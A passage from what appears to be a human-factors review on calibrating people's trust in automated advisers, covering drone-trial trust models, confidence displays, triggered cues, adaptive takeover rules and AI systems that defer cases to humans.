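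Their task was to find a target in aerial images with one of two helpers: a human commander who was always right but took five seconds, or an automated assistant that answered immediately and was right 70% of the time. Information about the age of the data and the number of sensors gave hints about when the assistant would fail. Lebiere and colleagues left the model's parameters at their default values and compared its estimates with the ratings of 16 people from an earlier experiment:

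| Information shown | Mean human rating of the assistant | Model's mean estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Age of the data | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Number of sensors | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Both, as text | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Both, as a picture | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Both columns estimate reliability, so a builder could compare them directly with the assistant's true reliability of 0.70, which people and the model both slightly overestimated. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* treats belief in reliability as only one part of trust, but that is the part an adviser's record can correct.

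However, the model's ratings match the human ratings only on average. The human ratings had standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15, while the model's were about 0.06 in three of the four conditions. With default settings, the model describes a typical user, but an intervention requires information about the particular user.

The model can also predict effects that a plain count misses. In one simulation, Lebiere and colleagues made the assistant fail more often, either at random throughout or only in the first third of the trials. The total number of extra failures was about the same, so an undiscounted Beta estimate would end up about the same too. But when the model was shown only one kind of information, it chose the commander in 49% of trials if the extra failures came early and 40% if they were spread throughout. The simulation did not test these predictions on people.

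Other recent work aims to avoid estimating trust. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* describes Pred-RC, a system that predicts how likely a person is to rely on the machine with and without a cue about its confidence, and compares the two predictions to decide whether to show the cue. This fits the purpose well, because the system only has to predict the behaviour it is meant to change. But it needs data on how people behave both with and without the cue, so some people must already have used the support.

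Estimating trust from behaviour alone remains difficult. Srinivasan and Thomason (2025), in *Adjust for Trust*, asked users after every case to rate their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The ratings helped predict how users would respond to the AI's advice on the next case. When doctors' trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. Srinivasan and Thomason then tried to infer the ratings from the interactions, using several simple rules and trained models. None was accurate enough to identify the moments of high and low trust, when a support system would act.

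### What questionnaires can and cannot tell

Behaviour reveals little about trust, and a study of US Army aviators suggests that the usual questionnaires are a poor substitute. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 aviators handle four simulated flight tasks at once. The aviators could switch on automation for any task, and the system sometimes prompted them to. Beforehand, they completed a six-item questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation. After each of four five-minute trials, they completed a 12-item checklist about their trust in this system.

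In questionnaires, aviators who were more trusting in general also reported more trust in the system. But neither questionnaire predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they switched it on themselves or whether they followed a prompt. The type of task made a large difference to how often they switched it on unprompted. They did so in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 for tracking a target, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when their workload was high.

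With 17 people, Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. The aviators also used automation about equally often whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, so they may not have noticed the difference in five minutes. Even so, the result fits the earlier point that choices alone don't reveal trust, since an aviator may switch on automation just because four tasks need attention at once.

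The aviators' results are compatible with those of Srinivasan and Thomason, who asked a single question about the AI after every case and used the answer to predict the next decision. The aviators' checklist, by contrast, covered a whole trial with four different tasks. An answer is likely to be more useful when the question is closer to the decision in time and content.

Frequent questions interrupt the work, though, and an operator watching two video feeds has little time for them. The answers also vary from moment to moment. *Modeling the quantum-like dynamics of human reliability ratings in Human-AI interactions* (2025) describes fluctuation in such ratings, both between people and within one person, as a main challenge for models of its kind. It also considers the possibility that people have no definite opinion of an AI's reliability until somebody asks. A sensible compromise is to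 ask occasionally and use the answers to correct a model that estimates trust from behaviour between questions.

### Checks before a model may drive an intervention

A builder can run most of these checks on recorded sessions, before any user sees an arrow or loses a decision:

1. **Try invented records.** An adviser who is always right should end up with the highest trust and one who is always wrong with the lowest. This takes minutes and would expose an error like the one in the printed code. Descriptive and prescriptive trust should also start at the same value for a person with no opinion.
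2. **Predict a new session.** Fit the model to one session and predict the same person's choices in another, counting only cases in which the advisers disagreed. It should do better than predicting the person's last choice or their most frequent one.
3. **Compare the numbers with people's own estimates.** Ask users now and then how often they expect each adviser to be right. If the model typically misses their answers by more than the gap that triggers an intervention, it is too inaccurate to use.
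4. **Count false alarms.** Simulate users whose trust exactly matches each adviser's true reliability, and record how often the system would step in. Do this for short records as well as long ones.
5. **Vary the workload.** Keep the advisers' records the same and make the task busier. If estimated trust changes while people's own ratings do not, the model is probably measuring time pressure.
6. **Replay the interventions.** Find the moments in old sessions at which the system would have stepped in, and compare the adviser it favoured with the one the person chose. The system's choice should be right more often than the person's, and more often than the best fixed rule. If it isn't, even a perfect estimate of the person's trust won't improve the team's results.

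## Advising the person through a display

Graphical advice has to show the trust estimates in a form a busy person can read at a glance. The drone trial used arrows, which are about as simple as a display can be but leave out information the person needs to choose an adviser.

### The arrows in the drone trial

Each participant could see up to three arrows, one for each adviser. After every feedback phase, the system recalculated the trust gaps and showed an arrow for each adviser whose gap was larger than 0.08 in either direction. A session had 49 feedback phases because participants classified the 98 areas two at a time.

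Van Maanen and colleagues chose 0.08, the average size of the gap in a pilot, to make sure that arrows would appear during the experiment. The method works for that purpose, but it is a poor guide to when people need help. Every group has an average gap, however good its calibration, so the same method would produce arrows even for people whose trust was almost perfect. It also doesn't account for how many correct answers people lose when the gap is 0.08.

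Suppose the system has made these estimates for one participant:

| Adviser | Descriptive trust | Prescriptive trust | Trust gap | Arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 0.80 | 0.70 | +0.10 | Yes |
| Teammate | 0.50 | 0.58 | −0.08 | No |
| Aid | 0.70 | 0.65 | +0.05 | No |

The teammate's gap equals the threshold but does not exceed it, so the participant sees only one arrow, which is about their trust in themselves.

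It is unclear which way that arrow points. In van Maanen and colleagues' general description, an upward arrow means "rely more", so this one should point down. But their formula gives an upward arrow for any gap above +0.08, which is over-trust. The formula may contain a mistake, or they may have wanted the arrow to show the direction of the error instead of the correction. If the program followed the formula while participants had learned the general description, every arrow advised the opposite of the right correction. Participants scored slightly higher with arrows than without, but the difference was not significant, so the results don't settle this. A builder can avoid the ambiguity by printing "rely less" beside the arrow and testing the program on an invented case of obvious over-trust.

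Even with the right direction, the arrow in this example is bad advice. It signals that the participant should rely on themselves less, but they have the best record of the three, so by the system's own estimates they should keep following their own answer. If they switch to the aid, they can expect to be right in 65% of areas instead of 70%.

The display can also stay blank when the participant is making a mistake. Suppose someone's trust is 0.70 in themselves and 0.66 in the aid, while the two records justify trust of 0.64 and 0.70. The gaps of +0.06 and −0.04 are too small to trigger an arrow, yet the person trusts themselves more than the aid, which has the better record. The display misses this because each arrow depends on trust in a single adviser and doesn't compare the two. Marking the adviser with the best record would avoid both errors without requiring an estimate of the person's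 trust.

### What to show

Designers have several alternatives to showing people their own error. Each requires different estimates and leaves the person with a different problem:

| Display | What the system must estimate | What the person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Overall reliability | How often the aid is right | Whether this case is typical, and how good they are themselves |
| Current confidence | The aid's chance of being right on this case | Their own chance of being right |
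| Both chances side by side | The aid's and the person's chance on this case | Whether to believe the estimates |
| Over- or under-trust | The adviser's record and the person's trust | Whom to follow on this case |

Only the last display needs descriptive trust. It is also the only one that can point out a habit the person has not noticed.

The best-known evidence for showing a system's confidence comes from aviation. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots an aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, and the other half received continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots who received updates had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely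 to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Displaying changes in confidence can help a pilot decide which piece of advice to doubt. An overall figure is the same for all 28 approaches, so it cannot serve this purpose. In the terms of Guo and colleagues, displaying these changes can reduce discrimination loss as well as reliance loss.

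Displaying a system's confidence works only if that confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Image classifiers commonly report the probability they assign to the chosen label, which is often high for wrong labels too. In *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, Warmsley and colleagues suggest this may be why an earlier study found no increase in trust when it displayed a classifier's confidence. They compared two versions of a classifier, both right on 80% of the images. One took its confidence from the label probability, and the other from a separate network trained to predict whether the label was correct. The system used the resulting confidence to decide when to ask the person for help.

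In the first of two rounds, with eight participants each, people reported about 34% more trust in the version with trained confidence. Warmsley and colleagues report that team performance improved by about 5% overall. Participants saw the confidence score only after they had decided whether to help, so the improvement came more from better-timed requests for help than from seeing the score.

Even accurate confidence leaves out half of the comparison. Suppose an AI is 60% sure of its answer. A common rule treats anything below 70% as a reason for doubt, but if the person has only a 50% chance of being right, they should still follow the AI. In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma and colleagues estimated both chances for every case and tried three ways of using them:

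- **Direct display.** Two gauges showed the person's and the AI's chance of being right, under a sentence stating which of them was more likely to be correct.
- **Changed order.** If the person had the better chance, they had to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. Otherwise they saw the recommendation at once.
- **Withheld answer.** The person always saw an explanation of the AI's reasoning, but saw its answer only when the AI had the better chance.

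In the experiment, 293 people judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Participants relied on the AI more appropriately with all three designs than when they saw only its confidence, especially when the AI was wrong. The designs also improved team performance. Participants' opinions of the process hardly differed between the designs.

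These estimates were more useful than a fixed rule in a separate test with 30 people. When only the person or only the AI was right, the method identified which one in 76.4% of cases, compared with 66.7% for a rule that trusted the AI whenever its confidence exceeded 70%. Always choosing the person, or always choosing the AI, would have been correct in about half of these cases, because the two were about equally accurate on this task.

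The estimate of each person's accuracy was still rough, correlating at only 0.48 with their actual accuracy, so a gauge makes it look more exact than it is. Ma and colleagues worry that a doctor whose ability the system overestimates could become falsely confident in a diagnosis. They designed the changed order and the withheld answer partly to avoid this. The drawback is that a person who does not know why the screen has changed cannot discount a wrong estimate, as they could if a gauge or arrow showed it.

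### When to show it

The pilots' confidence information was always available, but the drone trial's arrows appeared only when the system detected a problem. A constant display gives the person more to monitor, and they may stop noticing it. A triggered display avoids this but depends on the system detecting the right moments.

*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (Okamura and Yamada, 2020) tested triggered cues in an online drone simulator. At each checkpoint, participants either let the drone inspect a road for potholes or checked the picture themselves. In good weather the drone was right 90% of the time. After the sixth checkpoint a thunderstorm began, and the drone's reliability dropped to 50%. An indicator on the screen showed the drone's reliability throughout.

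The system treated relying on the drone during the storm as a sign of over-trust. If a participant did so, and had also done so at one or both of the previous two checkpoints, a cue followed right after the choice. Four groups each had a different cue and a fifth had none. The results for the 116 participants in the analysis were:

| Cue | Checked by hand, good weather | Checked by hand, storm | Correct results, storm |
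|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning triangle | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Text: "This choice might not be a good idea" | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Drone with cartoon eyes | 20% | 37% | 62% |

People who received no cue barely reacted to the storm or the indicator. All four groups that received cues checked by hand significantly more often once the storm began, but only the text group checked significantly more often than the no-cue group. The text group was also significantly better than the no-cue group at telling roads with potholes from roads without them. The share of correct results did not differ significantly between groups.

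Okamura and Yamada conclude that triggered cues can work where a constant display does not. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the constant display was an indicator and the successful cue was a sentence. The red triangle had the same trigger as the text but much less effect, so the wording seems to have mattered at least as much as the timing. The analysis also excludes 78 of the 194 participants, who flew off course and did not inspect enough checkpoints in time, which left groups of only 18 to 29 people.

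This task also did not require a model of anyone's trust. People who checked by hand during the cue period were right 86% to 90% of the time, so a standing instruction to check by hand in bad weather would probably have led to more correct answers than any cue did, though it would have taken longer.

Srinivasan and Thomason compared triggered and constant advice more directly, using explanations. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from their symptoms, with 30 cases per person. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. If the rating was below 5, the AI's next answer came with a few sentences supporting it. If the rating was above 8, the next answer came with a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons the answer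 might be wrong.

When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and the AI. When trust was high, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23%. Showing explanations every time helped less and sometimes did harm, as when constant supporting explanations made the doctors' decisions less accurate. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see an explanation for every answer see many misleading ones and lose trust in explanations generally.

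These experiments used a simulated AI. In a further test, 60 people answered the science questions with a small language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B. Half of them received explanations that depended on their trust. When they disagreed with the model, the results were:

| | No explanations | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision correct, when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
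| Correct AI answer rejected, when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong AI answer accepted, when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

These improvements are large, but the system relied on users' own trust ratings, and estimates from behaviour could not replace them. The comparison is also imperfect because explanations can change later trust, so the low-trust and high-trust moments in the two groups may come from different kinds of users and cases. Counter-explanations had a smaller benefit across all disagreements than at high-trust moments alone.

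Srinivasan and Thomason's trigger also differs from the trust gap because it responds to extreme trust, whether or not that trust is misplaced. A rating of 9 may be right for an excellent AI, and a counter-explanation would then only give the user a reason to doubt good advice. They recognise this and suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual trustworthiness instead.

### Competing with the task for attention

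Operators have to look away from the footage to read an arrow. Participants in the drone trial already had two video feeds, a map and the colour-coded answers of three advisers to watch. Van Maanen and colleagues kept the arrows simple because following changing information is demanding, but still suspected that participants had trouble attending to the task and the support at once. They point out that McGuirl and Sarter's pilots could use physical sensations as well as what they saw, while the drone task was entirely visual. They recommend making future support less intrusive.

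One way to do this is to show the arrow only in the reliance phase, when participants have already classified the area and must choose an adviser. Before then, it can only distract them from counting tanks and civilians. With two areas in progress at once, the display would have to mark which one the advice is about.

A system can also advise the person with sound, but only if the person can hear it. Okamura and Yamada think that the thunderstorm and the drone's noise may have drowned out their falling tone. They showed their visual cues for two seconds next to the button for automatic inspection, where participants were already looking, which probably made the cues easy to see. But the modest effect of the red triangle suggests that people can notice a warning without knowing what to do about it.

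### Warnings, reasons and pauses

A warning can fail even when it includes instructions. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, a 2025 study from the University of Western Australia, participants managed uncrewed vehicle missions by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. When the system classified a participant's trust as inappropriate, it instructed them to take their time and check the information on the display carefully. This feedback did not make their use of the automation more accurate.

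The researchers also varied how transparent the automation was. With higher transparency, participants used the advice more accurately and decided faster. They also reported less workload, more trust and better usability. The feedback, which reminded participants to look at the display carefully, did not add to these benefits.

Making users wait before they decide may work better than asking them to take their time. In one of Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, users whose trust was high had to wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide. The wait gave them time to compare the answer with their own, and they relied on the AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. Users whose trust was low instead saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the answer appeared. This delay gave them nothing to evaluate, and it did not help. The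 message was also an attempt to earn trust by deception, because the AI did no extra reasoning.

Some of the supporting explanations' benefit may also have come from a delay. Users who received an explanation had to wait 15 seconds before making their final decision, and the experiment had no condition in which low-trust users waited as long without one.

Most of the successful designs gave people something they could use on the case in front of them. Pilots saw the aid's current confidence, and Ma's participants saw their own chances of being right compared with the AI's. Counter-explanations gave specific reasons for doubt, and the text cue was about the choice the participant had just made. The Australian feedback encouraged participants to take care but didn't identify what was wrong with the advice or with their judgement of it. The drone trial's arrows were between these two kinds of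 design, because they identified an adviser but gave no information about the current area.

The forced pause does not fit this pattern, since it adds no information. It may help people use what they already know, in which case it would help only those who know enough to spot a bad answer. The room for improvement also matters. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, laypeople were right 67% of the time without help and doctors 74%, compared with 71% for the well-calibrated AI. When the person and the AI are this close in accuracy, choosing well between their answers on each case can improve results a lot. These studies differ in their tasks, users and triggers all at once, so any explanation of why some succeeded and others failed is still partly a guess.

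### Advice about advice

A person who is shown an arrow has to decide whether to follow it, which is another reliance decision. In Van Maanen's pattern-learning data, students picked the right adviser about 59% of the time in the cases where the choice mattered, and the machine's rule did so about 66% of the time. If the machine had advised the students, and they had followed its advice in a random half of these cases, they would have been right about 62.5% of the time. If they had always followed it, they would only have matched the machine. To do better, they would have had to recognise when its advice was wrong, which is much the same skill as knowing when to doubt the original aid.

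People do ignore such advice. Even in Okamura and Yamada's most successful group, participants relied on the drone at 37% of checkpoints during the period when cues could appear. An operator may have good reason to ignore arrows, since a system with a short record produces many false alarms. Nobody told participants in the drone trial whether the arrows had been good advice, so they would have had to track this themselves while classifying the next two areas.

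People can also believe the support too readily. Warmsley and colleagues note that unreliable cues can worsen calibration. Ma and colleagues cite a study in which explanations with no useful content produced about as much trust as real ones. Srinivasan and Thomason's supporting explanations carry a similar risk, because a language model wrote one for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. The benefits outweighed this risk when trust was low, but a fluent defence of a wrong answer may convince a user who already trusts the AI.

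A display can make its advice easier to check by including the evidence. A message such as "The aid was right in 8 of the last 10 disagreements, and you followed it in 4" takes longer to read than an arrow, but the person can compare it with what they remember and see that it covers only ten cases. In a task as fast as the drone trial, the display would have to show such details during a break.

A builder can also test how people treat the advice by counting how often they follow it when it is right and how often when it is wrong. If both rates are high, people are obeying the display, and if both are low, they are ignoring it. Leaving the decision to them improves on the system's own choice only if they reject enough wrong advice to make up for the right advice they also reject.

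## Letting the system take over the decision

When the system takes over a decision, a person can't ignore it as they could an arrow on a display, so a poor estimate can do more damage under adaptive autonomy.

### The three levels in the drone trial

After every feedback phase, the system adds up the sizes of the three trust gaps, regardless of whether they show over-trust or under-trust:

total gap = |gap for the participant| + |gap for the teammate| + |gap for the aid|

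The total determines who makes the reliance decision:

| Total gap | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.20 | The participant |
| 0.20 to 0.25 | The participant, if they choose an adviser and press a confirmation key in time; otherwise the system |
| 0.25 or more | The system |

The published rules overlap at exactly 0.20 and 0.25, so a programmer has to choose which level applies at those values. Whenever the system decides, it uses the answer from the adviser with the highest prescriptive trust.

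In the earlier arrow example, the participant over-trusted themselves by 0.10 and the aid by 0.05, and under-trusted the teammate by 0.08. These gaps add up to 0.23, so the participant has to confirm their choice. Suppose they then misclassify an area. Prescriptive trust in them falls from 0.70 to 0.67 while their trust in themselves stays at 0.80, so they now over-trust themselves by 0.13. If nothing else changes, the total reaches 0.26 and the system takes over.

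This takeover does not change the answer. The participant still has the highest prescriptive trust, at 0.67 against 0.65 for the aid, so the system uses the participant's answer. The participant also trusts themselves most, so they would have chosen the same answer without the takeover.

Like the arrows, the total shows how far a person's trust is off, but not whether it leads them to choose the wrong adviser. If someone over-trusts all three advisers by 0.10, their total is 0.30 and the system takes over the decision, even though they rank the advisers correctly.

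A participant who chose no adviser at the first level received the worst possible score for that area, but at the other two levels the takeover rule also meant that the system's choice counted instead. Adaptive autonomy could therefore improve slow participants' scores even if the system were no better at choosing advisers.

### Takeover may have been common

Van Maanen and colleagues do not report how often the system took over. In their pilot, the average gap was 0.08 per adviser, which they also used as the arrow threshold. Three average gaps add up to 0.24, just below the 0.25 at which the system always decides. This suggests that the system began taking over when miscalibration was close to ordinary levels.

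This is an inference, and the actual frequency depends on how much the gaps varied. If the gaps were independent and followed a bell curve around zero with an average size of 0.08, the system would take over about 43% of the time, participants would decide freely about 39% of the time, and they would have to confirm their choice about 19% of the time. Real gaps are unlikely to be independent, and the gaps in the main experiment may have differed from those in the pilot.

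Estimation error alone could also cause many takeovers. In the earlier false-alarm example, the person's trust of 0.70 in an adviser was exactly right. Under the same assumptions, but with three such advisers whose records are independent, the system would take over from that person about 69% of the time after ten cases and about 10% of the time after 50. Adding the absolute values of the three gaps also adds their errors, because errors in opposite directions cannot cancel out.

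The two models' starting values differ by 0.17, which makes this worse. With three advisers, the differences add up to 0.5, twice the takeover threshold, before anyone has classified an area. Tuning the models to each participant may have prevented this in the trial.

The trial is harder to interpret without the frequency of takeovers. If takeovers were common, participants in this condition mostly worked with a machine that followed the adviser with the best record, which is close to a fixed rule. If takeovers were rare, the system had few chances to change the team's score.

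### When a takeover pays

A takeover can go wrong because the system should have left the decision to the person, or because it chooses badly after stepping in. Its effect depends on both choices:

| | System picks a right adviser | System picks a wrong adviser |
|---|---|---|
| **Person would have picked a right adviser** | No change | One correct answer lost |
| **Person would have picked a wrong adviser** | One correct answer gained | No change |

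Adding up all the takeovers gives:

net gain = number of takeovers × (system's accuracy − person's accuracy)

To judge whether a takeover helps, the system's accuracy and the person's must both be measured on the cases the system takes over. If the system takes over 40 areas and picks a right adviser in 30 of them, the team gains four correct answers if the person would have got 26 right, and loses two if the person would have got 32 right. The system's accuracy over the whole session is a poor guide to this effect, because the trigger may select areas where the system does unusually badly.

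A system whose trigger activates only when the person is about to choose wrongly can't replace a correct answer with a wrong one, even if it chooses poorly. Neither can a system that always chooses correctly, even if it takes over every area. Real systems have imperfect triggers and make imperfect choices, so a builder has to measure the two together.

In the drone trial, van Maanen and colleagues found no significant difference between how well participants and the system made reliance decisions, but they omitted the detailed results for brevity. With only 18 participants, the trial could have missed a real difference, but it provides no evidence that the system made better reliance decisions than participants, which it must do for takeover to help. They suspect that choosing an adviser was too easy for support to help much.

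The system also discards useful information, because it follows the adviser with the best record even when the other two agree on a different answer. Suppose the aid is right on 80% of areas and each participant on 70%, that all three make errors independently, and that their wrong answers are spread evenly over the two wrong classifications. In about 14 of every 100 areas, the two participants agree with each other and the aid gives a different answer. The system would follow the aid in all 14, although the participants are right in about ten of them and the aid in about four.

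Following any two advisers who agree, and the aid when all three differ, would be right in about 86 of 100 areas, compared with 80 for always following the aid. The benefit would be smaller if both participants overlook the same camouflaged tank. But the example shows how a system can correctly detect that someone trusts the aid too little and still make a worse choice than that person would have.

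### What should trigger a takeover

Designers used other triggers before they had models of trust. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports an early experiment on whether giving a task back to people would make them better at noticing automation failures. Over three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulator, participants did a tracking task and managed fuel while monitoring an automated engine-status task.

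In one group, everyone took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session. In another, participants took it over only if their monitoring had fallen below a set standard. The task stayed automated throughout for the control groups. All groups missed most failures in the first 40 minutes of automation. Once the automation was back on, both groups that had done the task manually detected significantly more failures.

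Van Maanen and colleagues contrast this success with their own result, noting that Parasuraman and colleagues used task performance as the trigger, while the drone system used estimated trust calibration. They suggest that this estimate may have been too inaccurate. It seems at least as important that Parasuraman and colleagues gave work back to the person, whereas the drone system took a decision away. In the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, the group that changed over on a schedule also improved, so the experiment does not show that measuring each person's performance was necessary.

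Based on the experiment, the system could also respond to over-trust by withholding its recommendations for a while when an operator accepts all of them, and having the operator classify areas alone. Accuracy would drop somewhat during this period if the aid is better than the operator, but the operator may notice the aid's errors more readily afterwards. Adaptive autonomy in the drone trial lacked this option because it could only leave the reliance decision with the participant or take it away.

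Workload is another possible trigger. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* says the goal is to keep a person's workload within a suitable range, because people lose track of the situation when they have too little to do as well as when they have too much. The paper therefore calls for automation to do less when things become quiet.

A takeover triggered by high workload can be worthwhile even if the system chooses no better than the person, provided it frees enough time for other work. The drone system could free very little time because it took over only after both participants had watched the footage and given their classifications. It saved them only the choice between three visible answers. To reduce their workload substantially, it would have had to classify some areas without them.

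The available triggers measure different things, and a high value on one need not mean that the person will choose badly:

- A **trust gap** can show a lasting bias towards or against an adviser, but the bias may not affect the current choice.
- **Poor performance** can show that something is wrong, but the person may be struggling with the footage while choosing advisers well.
- **High workload** can show that the person needs time, but not that the system has a better answer.

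Lagu's *Adaptive function allocation for human-machine systems* compares two triggers for adaptation, performance and heart rate. It also compares reallocating a whole task with changing only part of it. Lagu counted errors, which are a better basis for choosing a trigger than how accurately the trigger measures a mental state. In van Maanen's thesis, van Maanen, Klos and van Dongen warn that badly timed support can disrupt the work, frustrate people and make them stop using the system.

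### Confirmation, switching and the display

At the middle level, van Maanen and colleagues' general design lets the person veto the system's decision, but in the trial participants had to confirm their own choice. Either way, the system's decision stands if the person does nothing.

To use a veto well, a person has to see what the system is about to do and judge whether it is wrong. In the confirmation version, they make their own choice and then press a key to confirm it. The key press adds no information, and a participant who chooses correctly but forgets it can lose a correct answer.

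The choice that takes effect when an operator does nothing matters most when the operator is busy. A designer could keep the operator's choice unless they accept the system's proposal. This protects a good operator who runs out of time to respond, but it also leaves the system's better choices unused when an operator is overwhelmed. The default should depend on how accurate the operator and the system each are on hurried decisions.

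The middle level covered a range of only 0.05, and a single feedback phase could move the total across it. Suppose a participant has been right on seven of ten areas, which gives an undiscounted Beta estimate of 0.62. If they get the next two wrong, the estimate drops to 0.53. With the other numbers unchanged, their trust gap changes by 0.08, so the total can move from free choice to takeover, skipping confirmation. After 35 correct answers in 50 areas, two errors would change the estimate by only about 0.02. The middle level can therefore be too narrow at the start of a session even if it is wide enough later.

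Control can also switch rapidly when the total is close to a threshold. If the total goes from 0.24 to 0.26, back to 0.24 and then to 0.26, control changes three times. The drone trial had 49 feedback phases in about ten minutes, so control could change about every 12 seconds, and participants would have to keep checking whether their choices counted.

The usual remedy is to set a lower threshold for giving control back than for taking it. A system that takes over at 0.25 and returns control below 0.18 would switch only once in this sequence. A minimum period between changes has a similar effect. Both make the system slower to correct a mistaken takeover, so they should not be used to hide an unreliable estimate.

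Returning control is also difficult for a system that infers trust from choices, because the person makes no reliance decisions while the system is deciding. The system may keep acting on an old estimate after the person's trust has changed. Occasionally asking the person for a choice during a takeover would keep the estimate current and show whether they would have done better than the system. The person should know that these choices do not affect the decision.

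The screen showed participants the current level: a square around a small picture of a computer meant that they decided, and a square around a large picture meant that the system did. This shows people who is in charge but not which adviser the system will follow. Showing that adviser would let them spot a bad choice, which is useful only if they can still veto or report it. The level should also stay fixed during each reliance phase, so control does not change while someone is reaching for a key.

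### AI that hands cases to people

A system can estimate its own chance of being right, rather than assess the person, and hand over the cases where that chance is low. *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2022) found that a team of people and an AI did better than the AI alone only when the AI chose which cases to hand over. The 2019 working-paper version, *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, describes the experiments in detail.

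In the main experiment, 449 online workers assigned 100 pictures of animals and everyday objects to one of ten categories each. One group worked alone. Another could hand any picture to an image classifier, knowing how accurate it was overall but not what it would answer. For the remaining group, the AI did the handing over. It kept a picture if its confidence in its best answer was at least 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise used the person's answer. The results were:

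| Who classified the pictures | Correct |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could hand pictures to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that handed pictures to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect choice between person and AI | 89.9% |

When the AI could hand decisions over to a person, the team gained about 10 of the 13 points between the AI alone and a perfect choice of who decides. The team beat the AI alone for all but three of the 146 people paired with it. The exact confidence threshold mattered little, since accuracy stayed above 84% for thresholds between 65% and 81%.

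The AI's confidence depended on the picture, unlike the track records in the drone system. It averaged 76.9%, close to the AI's actual accuracy of 77%.

People were much worse at choosing what to hand over. Fügener and colleagues considered whether participants disliked using the AI, lacked a good strategy or could not tell which pictures they would get wrong. In a second experiment, 453 people rated their certainty about each picture from 1 to 4. One group could hand over pictures freely, another received advice to hand over every picture they rated below 4, and in a third the system handed those pictures over automatically.

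In the automatic version, the system takes over when the person is in doubt. People in that group were right on 77.5% of pictures, significantly more than the 74.8% under free choice but hardly more than the 77.0% for the AI alone. The group that received advice was right on 76.7% and followed the strategy fairly closely, handing over 34% of pictures compared with 13% under free choice.

Fügener and colleagues conclude that people were willing to use the AI but could not judge their own ability on difficult pictures. Among pictures that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly, average certainty was not significantly related to average accuracy. Certainty ratings were also higher in the automatic group, possibly because some people overstated their certainty to stop the AI from taking over. A trigger that relies on self-reports lets users avoid takeover, and they may do so when they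 should not.

The automatic rule may also have failed because many of the pictures people were unsure about were also hard for the AI. People who could choose freely were right on 87% of the pictures they kept and felt fully certain about. If the automatic group did as well on the pictures it kept, the AI was right on only about 59% of those it took over. The true figure may be higher, since people probably overstated their certainty on some pictures. But a builder who compares an unsure person's accuracy with the AI's average of 77% will overestimate the gain from letting the AI decide.

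Having the AI hand over decisions still worked when the researchers reduced the resolution of the pictures. The AI's accuracy alone dropped to 54% and people's alone was 48%, but the combination reached about 63% with a threshold of 50%. This threshold was the best one in a simulation, though nearly every other threshold also gave higher accuracy than either the AI or people alone.

However, the AI never distributed pictures during these experiments. People classified all 100, and Fügener and colleagues calculated afterwards which answers the AI would have used. Someone who receives only the difficult pictures may tire sooner, or put in more effort because they know the AI is unsure. *Task delegation from AI to humans*, which combines a literature review with interviews, identifies tensions specific to work that an AI assigns to people. A live trial is needed to show whether the improvement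 persists despite these tensions.

### Learning when to defer

A fixed threshold doesn't account for people being better at some cases than others. Suppose the AI is 65% confident about a dog's breed. Under the rule above, it would hand the picture to a person, because people are right 71.7% of the time on average. But if people recognise only 40% of dog breeds, the AI should classify the picture itself.

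Learning to defer replaces this average with an estimate for the case at hand. As *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) recounts, Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed it further in 2020 by treating the AI's predictions and its decisions to defer as a joint problem. Training aims to reduce the team's total errors:

team error = share of cases the AI keeps and gets wrong + share of cases it hands over and the person gets wrong

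The best rule hands a case to the person when the person is more likely than the AI to get it right. Joint training can also change what the AI learns. The AI can improve on pictures that people get wrong, even if it stays weak on those they classify easily, so the best AI for the team may not be the most accurate one on its own.

The same principle would suit the drone trial. The system could use the number of objects, the camouflage and whether two advisers agree to choose the adviser most likely to be right about the current area, rather than the one with the best overall record. It would not have to estimate how much the participant trusts any adviser, but it would need past cases that include every adviser's answer and the correct one. A new operator provides few such cases at first, a shortage that *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) addresses.

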